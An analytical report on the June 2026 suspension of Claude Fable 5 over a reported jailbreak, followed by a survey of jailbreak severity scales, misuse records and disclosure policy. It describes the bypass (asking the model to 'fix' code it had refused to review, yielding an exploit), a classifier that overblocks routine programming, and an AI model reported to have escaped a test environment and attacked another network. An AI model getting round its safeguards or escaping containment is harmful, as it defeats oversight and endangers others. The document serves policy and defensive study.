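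## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, a single reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, and it stayed off for more than two weeks. Officials treated the jailbreak as a threat to national security. Anthropic considered it minor, and an outside expert who had read the evidence said it was not a jailbreak.

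### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with the restricted Mythos 5. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that created a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government before release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

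Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers found a jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

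According to Axios's source at Anthropic, the government telephoned the company at 1 pm Washington time on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 pm, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had disabled both models for everyone.

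### What the Amazon researchers found

Hardly anyone outside the companies and the government had read Amazon's report when the dispute began. The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked for her opinion of the report. She founded Luta Security, which helps organisations deal with reports of security flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then asked it to fix the code instead, and took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the fixes.

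Anthropic says that the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. This is compatible with Moussouris's description, because a script that tests a fix may have to attempt the original attack.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

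Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. A greater weakness is that the tests covered only the tasks in that report. Testing a bypass on tasks that weaker models can also do doesn't show whether it unlocks capabilities that only the strongest model has.

Anthropic says the bypass did not expose any ability unique to Mythos-level models. That may well be true, but Anthropic's published comparisons do not establish it. To find out, testers would have to try the bypass on harder tasks, where Mythos 5 succeeds and weaker models fail.

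### The government's reasons

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter cited a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models. But the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg article in NewsTimes.

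Officials said more to journalists and on social media. White House adviser David Sacks, whose account appears in Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, said that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response to the problem. People close to Anthropic disputed much of this:

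| Point in dispute | Government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass unlocked | The full hacking abilities of the more advanced model | Routine defensive work that weaker models can also do |
| How the talks on 12 June went | Officials spent hours trying to persuade the company | The company got a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat |
| Whether Anthropic refused to act | Amodei would neither fix the flaw nor withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything |

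The first disagreement matters most for judging the jailbreak, and the government has published no evidence for its side. We Got This Covered, an entertainment site, reports that a White House official claimed the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. Even if that is accurate, it is much easier to confirm that a bypass works than to establish how much it lets users do.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. When a member asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were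 extraordinarily strong. CAISI could believe both that the safeguards were strong and that they were not enough for a model this dangerous. The case for the order would then rest on the model's abilities, with the jailbreak as supporting evidence.

Other evidence suggests that the jailbreak was only part of the reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it gave more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean company that they suspected of links to China. One official told Axios that no rival model matched Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the administration.

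Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations. CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner wondered whether security was the real motive. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the suspension.

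The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had long advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Even with a firmer legal basis, export controls would have been an awkward response to a jailbreak. They govern who may receive a technology, and the letter set no standard for how serious a flaw must be or how well a company must repair it.

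### The objections from security professionals

Moussouris objects to calling the behaviour a bypass. She argues that defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. She also says that many foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls cannot reach, would match Fable 5 within months.

Moussouris had seen export controls hinder defenders before. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered vulnerability disclosure and responses to break-ins. She served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating it and won exemptions for defensive work.

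Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The signatories argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it. According to SC Media, they sent the letter, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on 14 June. Reuters reported that more than 80 people signed it that day, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the total at nearly 150 two days later.

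According to *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos told Axios that the exploit demonstration seemed to be what had alarmed the White House. Defenders also need such demonstrations to check whether a flaw is dangerous.

The letter is good evidence that many practitioners valued these models, but weak evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the Amazon report. A post on the security blog flyingpenguin, *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, accuses many of the signatories of arguing the opposite about Mythos nine weeks earlier. Someone could consistently believe that Mythos is dangerous without safeguards and that a narrow bypass of Fable 5 is harmless. But the signatories also wanted the government to lift the restrictions on Mythos 5, so the criticism has some force.

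### The new classifier and the return

Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may reveal something, but not enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often.

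The 99% figure is for one technique and does not show how well the classifier would stop variations on it. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit. An attacker with tasks like those in the Amazon report may therefore lose very little. The classifier adds much more protection if the bypass also works on harder tasks that Fable 5 can do and Opus 4.8 cannot, but Anthropic says that the bypass unlocked no such capabilities. If so, the main benefit of the classifier was probably that it helped Anthropic get the controls lifted.

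Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. Anthropic blocked the reported technique, but the additional false positives suggest that she was right about the harm to defensive use.

Anthropic also made commitments to the government. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who wrote about Lutnick's final letter for Reuters, the company agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic's own list is more detailed:

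- Government testers will get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them.
- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

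Early access alone would probably not have prevented the dispute, since Anthropic says it had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The two sides had not agreed on how to decide when a jailbreak is serious enough that a developer should withdraw a model. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a scale to rate the severity of jailbreaks.

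### What each view would have advised

Someone who expects vulnerabilities to last would not have been surprised on 12 June. Hall's team at 0DIN had found that 11 older jailbreaks also worked on Fable 5, so a rule that any jailbreak justifies withdrawal would have applied even without Amazon's discovery. Anthropic argues in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that such a rule would halt almost all new releases by leading developers. Someone who expects vulnerabilities to last would naturally advise keeping the model running and protecting the systems that attackers might target. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, gave Herrera and Nolan similar advice.

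The belief that every safeguard eventually fails can also support a much stricter policy. By this reasoning, a developer should not rely on safeguards to keep the public away from Mythos-level hacking abilities, and Anthropic should not have released Fable 5. A universal jailbreak would have strengthened this argument and shown the flaw in the more relaxed advice, because the fact that every model has jailbreaks is no reason to ignore one that gives thousands of strangers the abilities of Mythos 5.

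People who want to make abuse difficult would probably have advised Anthropic to leave Fable 5 running, block the technique and watch for accounts using it. The company already kept customer data for 30 days to help it investigate jailbreaks. Judged only by difficulty, though, Fable 5 did badly in the Amazon report, since the researchers found their bypass within a few days of the launch. A better defence of Fable 5 is that the bypass seems to have reached only the low-risk requests that Anthropic blocks as a safety margin.

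If the jailbreak had been universal, leaving the model running during the repair could have been a serious mistake. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days, though some of that time went to negotiations and Anthropic may have finished the classifier earlier. Even in a few days, attackers could have collected unknown flaws in other companies' software. They would still have known about those flaws after Anthropic closed their accounts or blocked the jailbreak.

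If only added harm matters, the obvious test was to give the same tasks to other available models. Anthropic did this and found no difference, which is the best published evidence that the suspension was unnecessary. The security writer Bruce Schneier also doubted that Fable 5 was unusual. In an article quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), he assumes that other leading models are at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year behind.

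But this test could have given the same reassuring result for a universal jailbreak. If researchers demonstrate a powerful bypass only on easy tasks, weaker models will match the demonstration and the bypass will appear to add no harm. Weaker models should be compared with the most dangerous thing the bypass can unlock, which takes longer to establish. Schneier's estimate would not have been very reassuring either, because a lead of a few months gives attackers enough time to break into a great many companies.

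Officials had to decide before anyone could do that work. Suppose that each day without Fable 5 costs its users $20 million, and that each day with a universal jailbreak in circulation causes $1 billion of harm. Switching the model off is then worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is universal exceeds

20 million / 1 billion = 2%

These figures are invented, but they show how a suspension could be reasonable at first and unreasonable later. On 12 June, several companies were calling the White House and few people had read the evidence, so an official might well have put the chance above 2%. If tests on harder tasks had then lowered it to 0.1%, each further day of suspension would have cost $20 million to prevent an expected $1 million of harm.

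In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi similarly thinks that there was no jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have taken the model down when the government asked. A smaller step might have been enough. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could perhaps have sent all programming requests there for a few days while testers checked the bypass on harder code. Programmers would have had a weaker model during that time, but Fable 5 would have stayed available for other uses.

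## How the harm from a vulnerability is assessed

The dispute over Fable 5 might have been shorter if Anthropic and the government had already agreed on how to rate a jailbreak. Software companies have shared a system for rating flaws in their software for nearly two decades, and the new scales for jailbreaks are partly based on it.

### Why the software score fits poorly

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The base score depends on features of the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, whether they need an account, and how much data or control they gain. A flaw that lets strangers read files from one version of a web server has much the same effect on every copy of that version, so its score can stay the same for years.

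A jailbreak only removes a restriction, so the harm that follows depends on what the model can do and where it is running. The same jailbreak might produce a clumsy phishing email on one model and a working exploit on another. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that has free access to a company's production systems. One technique may work on both, but only the second can shut down the company's operations. CVSS scores also don't reflect whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

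The CVSS score has problems even with software. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random, because the score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a decision procedure called SSVC. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can help an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

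EPSS is possible because security companies record a great many real attacks on known software flaws. Jailbreaks have no comparable public record, so anyone designing a scale for them must rely much more on judgement.

### Anthropic's draft scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, which covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. It has four axes:

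| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if misused | Output that existing tools already provide |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | It works on a single software flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work | The user needs great skill with language models |
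| Discoverability | The technique is public, or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in using a language model. A jailbreak that took days of ingenious prompting but produced an attack no human expert had thought of would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation.

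The harm also depends on the quality of the model's output. If a jailbroken model lists 100 possible flaws in a program and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the real ones, so the model adds less to the attacker's capabilities.

Graders add the four scores and convert the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. If "several" means five, a critical jailbreak is 125 times as serious as one at level 1 (low).

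Adding scores makes sense on a scale of this kind because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them:

log(a × b) = log a + log b

A jailbreak that ten times as many people can find, and that helps each of them do ten times as much harm, is a hundred times worse. On a logarithmic scale, each factor of ten adds one step, so scores can be added instead of multiplied. But if a jailbreak gives attackers no new capability, the product would be zero, while the sum would still include the points for breadth and ease. Anthropic therefore stops scoring when the capability gain is zero and assigns the jailbreak to level 0.

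The calculated level is a floor. Graders may raise it but never lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- A single output is serious enough to need a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The jailbreak exploits something so basic to the model that a repair will take a long time.
- It combines with other known jailbreaks to create a much greater risk.

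The floor prevents a developer from calculating an inconvenient score and then explaining it away. But the developer can still score the individual axes in its own favor. Capability gain leaves the most room for this because its score depends on which tools the grader counts as alternatives.

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how the axes work together. Assuming nothing else could find the flaw in December 2021, the jailbreak would have had a high capability gain at that time. If the technique worked on no other flaw, it would have scored 0 for breadth, and the total might have been modest. Graders could then have raised the level, because a new critical flaw in widely used software is the kind of output Anthropic had in mind. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the grader can ignore the other axes.

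A CJS level needs to be reported with its date, the tools the grader compared the jailbreak with, and the tasks used for the comparison. Based on Anthropic's tests, the bypass that led to the suspension of Fable 5 would probably score zero, but those tests covered only tasks that weaker models could do.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026, with comments open until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

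The Forum kept Anthropic's four axes under slightly different names, and it also measures capability gain against what attackers can already get. Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic until it fails. Criminals can already hire someone to do this, so a jailbreak that gets a model to do it equally well scores zero for capability gain. The jailbreak would score higher if the model's attack were better than anything for sale.

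The Forum grades each axis from zero to three and groups the axes into severity and likelihood. Likelihood covers how easily people can find and use the jailbreak. For ease of discovery, zero means that finding the jailbreak takes a lot of computing power, special access or specialised infrastructure, and three means that anyone can look it up. For ease of deployment, zero means that a skilled person has to steer the model throughout, and three means that a novice can start an automated attack with little effort.

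Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. If the scores were simply added, a jailbreak that offers nothing new but scores three on every other axis would get nine points out of 12. A jailbreak with the maximum capability gain, two for scope and one on each of the other axes would get only seven. The ceiling prevents the first jailbreak from being rated above the second.

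The top grade for capability gain, a three, goes to a jailbreak that leaves a model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. This is a sensible measure of how completely the safeguards failed, but not quite of the added harm. A complete jailbreak could apparently get a three whether the model is slightly better than the free alternatives or far better. The Forum could fix this by tying the top grade to how far the model is ahead of those alternatives.

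If a jailbreak gets a zero from the Forum, the developer should still deal with it through ordinary platform rules and security practices.

### A score without a baseline

0DIN, the bug bounty operator, scores jailbreaks quite differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of companies whose models are affected, M is the share of models, R is the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt the technique, and F is the average fidelity, or quality, of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on models from three of five companies and on seven of ten models. An attacker can adapt it to two of three subjects, and the average fidelity is 80%, which gives a score of 6.95 out of 10.

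A jailbreak that works on only one of the ten models, the most dangerous one, but adapts to every subject with perfect fidelity scores 6.65 (V is 0.2, M is 0.1, and R and F are both 1). An attacker might easily prefer it to the jailbreak that scores 6.95, especially if the other models can do only what a search engine can.

The formula is still useful for deciding how many companies to warn, but it is a poor guide to abuse potential because it leaves out what the models can do and what attackers already have.

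### Biological and chemical misuse

The scales from Anthropic and the Forum cover only cyberattacks, and a biological version would need more than new examples. Anthropic gives its highest rating for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts as well as novices. In biology, a jailbreak that brings a novice close to an expert's ability could be more worrying, because there are far more novices than experts.

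Breadth would also need a different meaning. Many cyberattacks need several steps too, but a hacker can usually see within minutes whether a piece of code works and try again. A novice in a laboratory may discover a mistake only weeks later, or never find out which step went wrong. If making a weapon takes ten steps and a jailbreak gives correct help with each of them 90% of the time, the chance that all ten answers are right is

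0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

If each step has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing the whole process falls to about 0.1%. These figures assume that errors are independent and the novice cannot correct them. Even so, they suggest that a biological scale should give much more weight to reliability across the whole process than to the number of topics a jailbreak unlocks.

Outside testers already publish part of what such a scale would need. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards, for 54 models in chemistry and 54 in biology. For chemical weapons, the figure is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both added in November 2026. Gemini 4 Neon's figure for biological weapons is 6.2%. An estimate of harm would also need to include how useful the answers would be in a laboratory, which these rates don't measure.

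### Abuse that has come to light

Records of actual attacks ought to be the best check on any estimate of harm, and some exist. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions a campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 as the first large-scale cyber espionage conducted almost entirely by AI. It also mentions reports from mid-August 2026 that suspected Chinese government hackers had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country.

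Booz Allen, a consultancy, describes both cases at second hand and argues in the same document for faster investment in AI for attack and defence. It also cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which an AI model escaped from a test environment and attacked another organisation's network. That case is strong evidence of what models can do, but it was not abuse of a vulnerability in the sense used here, because no outsider was exploiting the model.

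The two espionage cases make it hard to dismiss abuse as hypothetical, but they are much weaker evidence of how harmful any particular jailbreak is. To assess that harm, an investigator would have to know whether safeguards should have stopped the attackers, how the attackers got past them, and what the attackers would have achieved with other tools. A hostile government may have skilled hackers who would have broken in anyway, but more slowly.

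The larger problem is abuse that nobody detects. A developer can examine only its own service, and it gets no records when a criminal runs its open-weight model on their own computer. Careless attackers are probably easier to catch, so anyone judging by the known cases may underestimate what skilled attackers do.

Trends in reported cases are misleading for a similar reason. If there are 100 cases of abuse each year, a developer that detects 20% of them in one year and 60% in the next will report 20 cases and then 60. Its figures would look worse because it had become better at detecting abuse.

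Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they failed to count, and a developer could borrow it. Two teams search the same records separately. If one finds 60 cases, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is

(60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Together the teams found 80 different cases, so they probably missed about 20. The estimate is correct only if the teams' searches are independent. If both miss the same well-disguised attackers, the true total is higher, and comparing the two lists won't reveal it.

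### An illustration of added harm

A rough model can show how the parts of an estimate fit together:

added harm = people who can use the flaw × chance of success × added harm per success × time exposed

The figures in this example are invented. An older model has a jailbreak that 200 criminals can use. Each has a 2% chance of success per month, so an average of four succeed each month. Each success does $50,000 more damage than the criminals could have done without the jailbreak. A newer model is four times as hard to exploit, but each success does ten times as much additional damage.

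| Case | People | Chance per month | Added harm per success | Months | Total added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, repaired after six months | 200 | 2% | $50,000 | 6 | $1.2 million |
| Newer model, repaired after one month | 200 | 0.5% | $500,000 | 1 | $0.5 million |
| Newer model, repaired after six months | 200 | 0.5% | $500,000 | 6 | $3 million |
| The same, but a free model catches up after two months | 200 | 0.5% | $500,000 | 2 | $1 million |
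| Newer model, repaired after one month, but the jailbreak is posted online | 5,000 | 0.5% | $500,000 | 1 | $12.5 million |

The newer model is safer than the older one if its developer repairs the vulnerability quickly, but more dangerous if the repair takes as long as before. Publication matters more than either in this example because it multiplies the number of people by 25.

In the fourth case, criminals can get the same help from the free model after two months, so the formula no longer counts later damage as harm from the jailbreak. If they switch to the free model and do just as well with it, their victims still lose $3 million over the six months.

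Some evidence is available for each factor. The number of people who can use a flaw depends partly on the cost of finding it, which FAR.AI estimated for its leaderboard. Gray Swan's figures are relevant to the chance of success.

The harm from each success may be rising fastest. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network without deliberately leaving a route into it. The models had to gain administrative control of the part that held the company's research. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time, in 15.4 hours and for $168.

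The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, so a complete jailbreak of either Astra model might give an attacker similar abilities. The same technique could completely jailbreak Sol without giving the attacker such abilities.

A real attack could be harder than the simulated one, in which nobody was monitoring the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration error let the models reach protected services more easily than the institute had intended. But a skilled person directing the model might do better than the model alone. Help Net Security notes that the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which an estimate of uplift would require.

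More capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken, but the loss also depends on the task. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which covers 28 jailbreaks and five models, the best models recalled facts almost as well when jailbroken as when not, but lost some accuracy on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning. Hacking a well-protected network requires that kind of reasoning, so the loss may still give some protection there, but a developer would be unwise to count on it.

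### Developers as their own graders

Everyone with a say in a vulnerability's severity rating has an interest in the result, since a low rating can save a developer from withdrawing a product and a high one can bring the finder money or attention. At present the developer usually makes the final decision. Gleave, whose organisation tests models for many leading developers, says that these developers listen to reports but dispute the severity of the findings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. The Future of Life Institute found that developers' wider safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

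Resilient Cyber warns that a scale run by the companies it applies to will have the same credibility problem as a software company that scores its own flaws. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks and is developing a broader score for flaws in AI systems. The writer is a founding member of that project, and so also has a stake in the recommendation. But the argument for a single shared scale is strong. If every company and regulator had its own, a "high" from one might be a "medium" from another, and nobody could compare their ratings.

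Independent assessors cannot easily judge capability gain for a closed model on their own. They would need to know what the model can do with its safeguards off, and only the developer can arrange that. The UK institute had this kind of access for its network test. Developers could reasonably provide the access and leave the scoring to someone else.

### Rare catastrophes and false precision

The formula above treats a million small thefts and one enormous disaster as equal if they cost the same on average. A jailbreak with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage has the same expected harm, $100 million, as one that is certain to cause $100 million of fraud. A government might reasonably worry more about the first, because insurers and police can cope with fraud but nobody can undo a disaster such as a pandemic.

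The probability in the first case is also close to a guess. If the chance is really 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion, and there may be no evidence that could tell the two apart. A clean record helps very little. If catastrophes happen at random at a steady average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in three years is

e⁻³ʳ

If catastrophes occurred independently at an average rate of one a year, the chance of seeing none in three years would be about 5%. Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only average rates above one a year. They rule out even less if models became much more capable during that time.

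An alternative is to work backwards from a disaster. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on modelling cyber threats says that analysts typically begin with the most severe outcomes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and recommends that they state the skills, tools and resources an attacker would need. A jailbreak that supplies the last of these that an attacker lacks deserves urgent attention, even if nobody can estimate the attack's probability. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* takes a similar approach to a first major attack and ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

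More ordinary estimates can also be very imprecise. If each of the four factors could be too high or too low by up to a factor of three, the total could be off by up to a factor of 3⁴, or 81. An estimate of $1 million would then cover a range from about $12,000 to $81 million. Independent errors partly cancel out, so a ninefold range either way is more realistic, but that is still too wide to justify treating $1.2 million as worse than $1 million.

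Broad severity levels hide uncertainty about the score without removing it. A grader who is unsure whether a jailbreak deserves one point or two still has to pick one, and that may move the jailbreak from medium to high. It would be more honest to publish a range of levels and the assumption that matters most. For example, a rating of "medium, or critical if the bypass also works on unfamiliar code" is more informative to a government than a single level.

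### How to test a scale

According to Kumari, the Forum plans to try its framework on different jailbreaks. The simplest test is to have several graders score the same jailbreaks separately, including graders from the developer, a rival company and a government institute. If each level is five times as serious as the one below, two graders who differ by two levels disagree about severity by a factor of 25. If the developer's graders consistently gave lower scores than the others, that would suggest self-grading is a problem in practice.

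Graders could agree with each other and all be wrong. To check their ratings of capability gain, testers could give the same difficult tasks to two groups of people with similar skill, one using the jailbroken model and the other using the best tools already available. If the ratings are accurate, jailbreaks rated high should help the first group much more than jailbreaks rated low. Testing every jailbreak this way would be expensive, but testers could do so for a small sample and use the results to correct the other ratings.

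It is harder to check jailbreak ratings against later abuse, as EPSS does with software. Developers are likely to fix the highest-rated jailbreaks first, so few people would manage to use them and their ratings would look exaggerated. Low-rated jailbreaks would stay open longer and might account for most of the recorded abuse. A fair comparison would count abuse per day before a fix and include open-weight models, where an old jailbreak can keep working for years.

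The scale should also predict harm better than simpler methods do. If ranking jailbreaks by capability gain alone predicts harm just as well, the other three axes add work and make the scale look more rigorous without improving its predictions. CVSS had been in use for years before researchers compared it with choosing at random which flaws to fix, and by then many organisations had built their repair schedules around it.

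## When to publish a flaw and when to hold it back

A severity rating measures how urgent a flaw is, but researchers still have to decide whom to tell. Publishing the flaw warns people who may be at risk and lets other researchers check the finding, but it also shows the technique to anyone who wants to misuse it. The choice is hardest for severe flaws, because the public most needs to know about the same flaws that attackers most want to learn.

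### Four options

When a researcher publishes the full details of a flaw immediately, users can take precautions, other companies can check whether their models share it, and the developer has a strong reason to fix it quickly. If attackers already know the technique, secrecy mainly keeps defenders from learning about it. But any reader can exploit a published flaw until the developer blocks it.

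Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw to the developer first and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period (the embargo). This is common practice for software, and HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, has joined a call to adapt it to AI. Without a deadline, a developer could keep the report secret forever and would have little reason to spend money on a fix.

Researchers can also disclose that a flaw exists, which models it affects and how often it works, but withhold the method. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends a version of this called "selective disclosure", in which evaluators are open about their work but withhold details that could enable misuse. In its summary of that advice, the UK AI Security Institute includes insights about jailbreaks among those details.

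When details of a flaw are withheld, readers have to take the finding on trust, which is awkward if the finder sells security tests or the developer disputes the result. SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates models for biological risks, partly addresses this in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*. When it redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions, and it does not let developers remove unfavourable findings.

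The last option is to keep even the flaw's existence secret from the public. This makes the most sense if nobody can repair the flaw, few people could find it, and abuse would have terrible consequences. But if attackers do find it, their victims will have had no warning.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the speed of the repair. Suppose that 10 attackers already know a technique and publication would raise the number to 500. The developer takes 30 days to block it after a private report, but only five days if the technique is public. Multiplying attackers by days gives a crude measure of exposure:

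| What the researcher does | Calculation | Attacker-days |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 500 × 5 | 2,500 |
| Tells the developer and publishes after the fix | 10 × 30 | 300 |
| Tells the developer, who does nothing, and publishes on day 60 | (10 × 60) + (500 × 5) | 3,100 |
| Tells nobody for a year | 10 × 365 | 3,650 |
| Publishes a flaw that nobody can fix, counted over a year | 500 × 365 | 182,500 |

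In this invented example, publication multiplies the number of attackers by 50, from 10 to 500, so it reduces exposure only if it makes the repair more than 50 times faster. If 400 of the 500 attackers had already known the technique, publication would reduce exposure if it shortened the repair time by more than a fifth. The calculation leaves out the steps potential victims could take if warned, which would favour publication.

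### Why software may be a poor guide

In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy to show that holding back was futile, and one of them pointed out that embargoes on software flaws often last only about a month.

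Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that comparisons with software assume too much. Publication usually favours defenders in software, but only because software has certain features that other fields may lack.

One reason to publish software flaws is that they can usually be fixed. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a discovery about door locks in 2003. A researcher from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal, showed how someone with one ordinary key to a large building could work out the master key. He admitted that there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

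Software fixes also spread more quickly than replacement locks, which somebody would have to install building by building. A company can repair its website for every visitor at once, and many programs update themselves over the internet.

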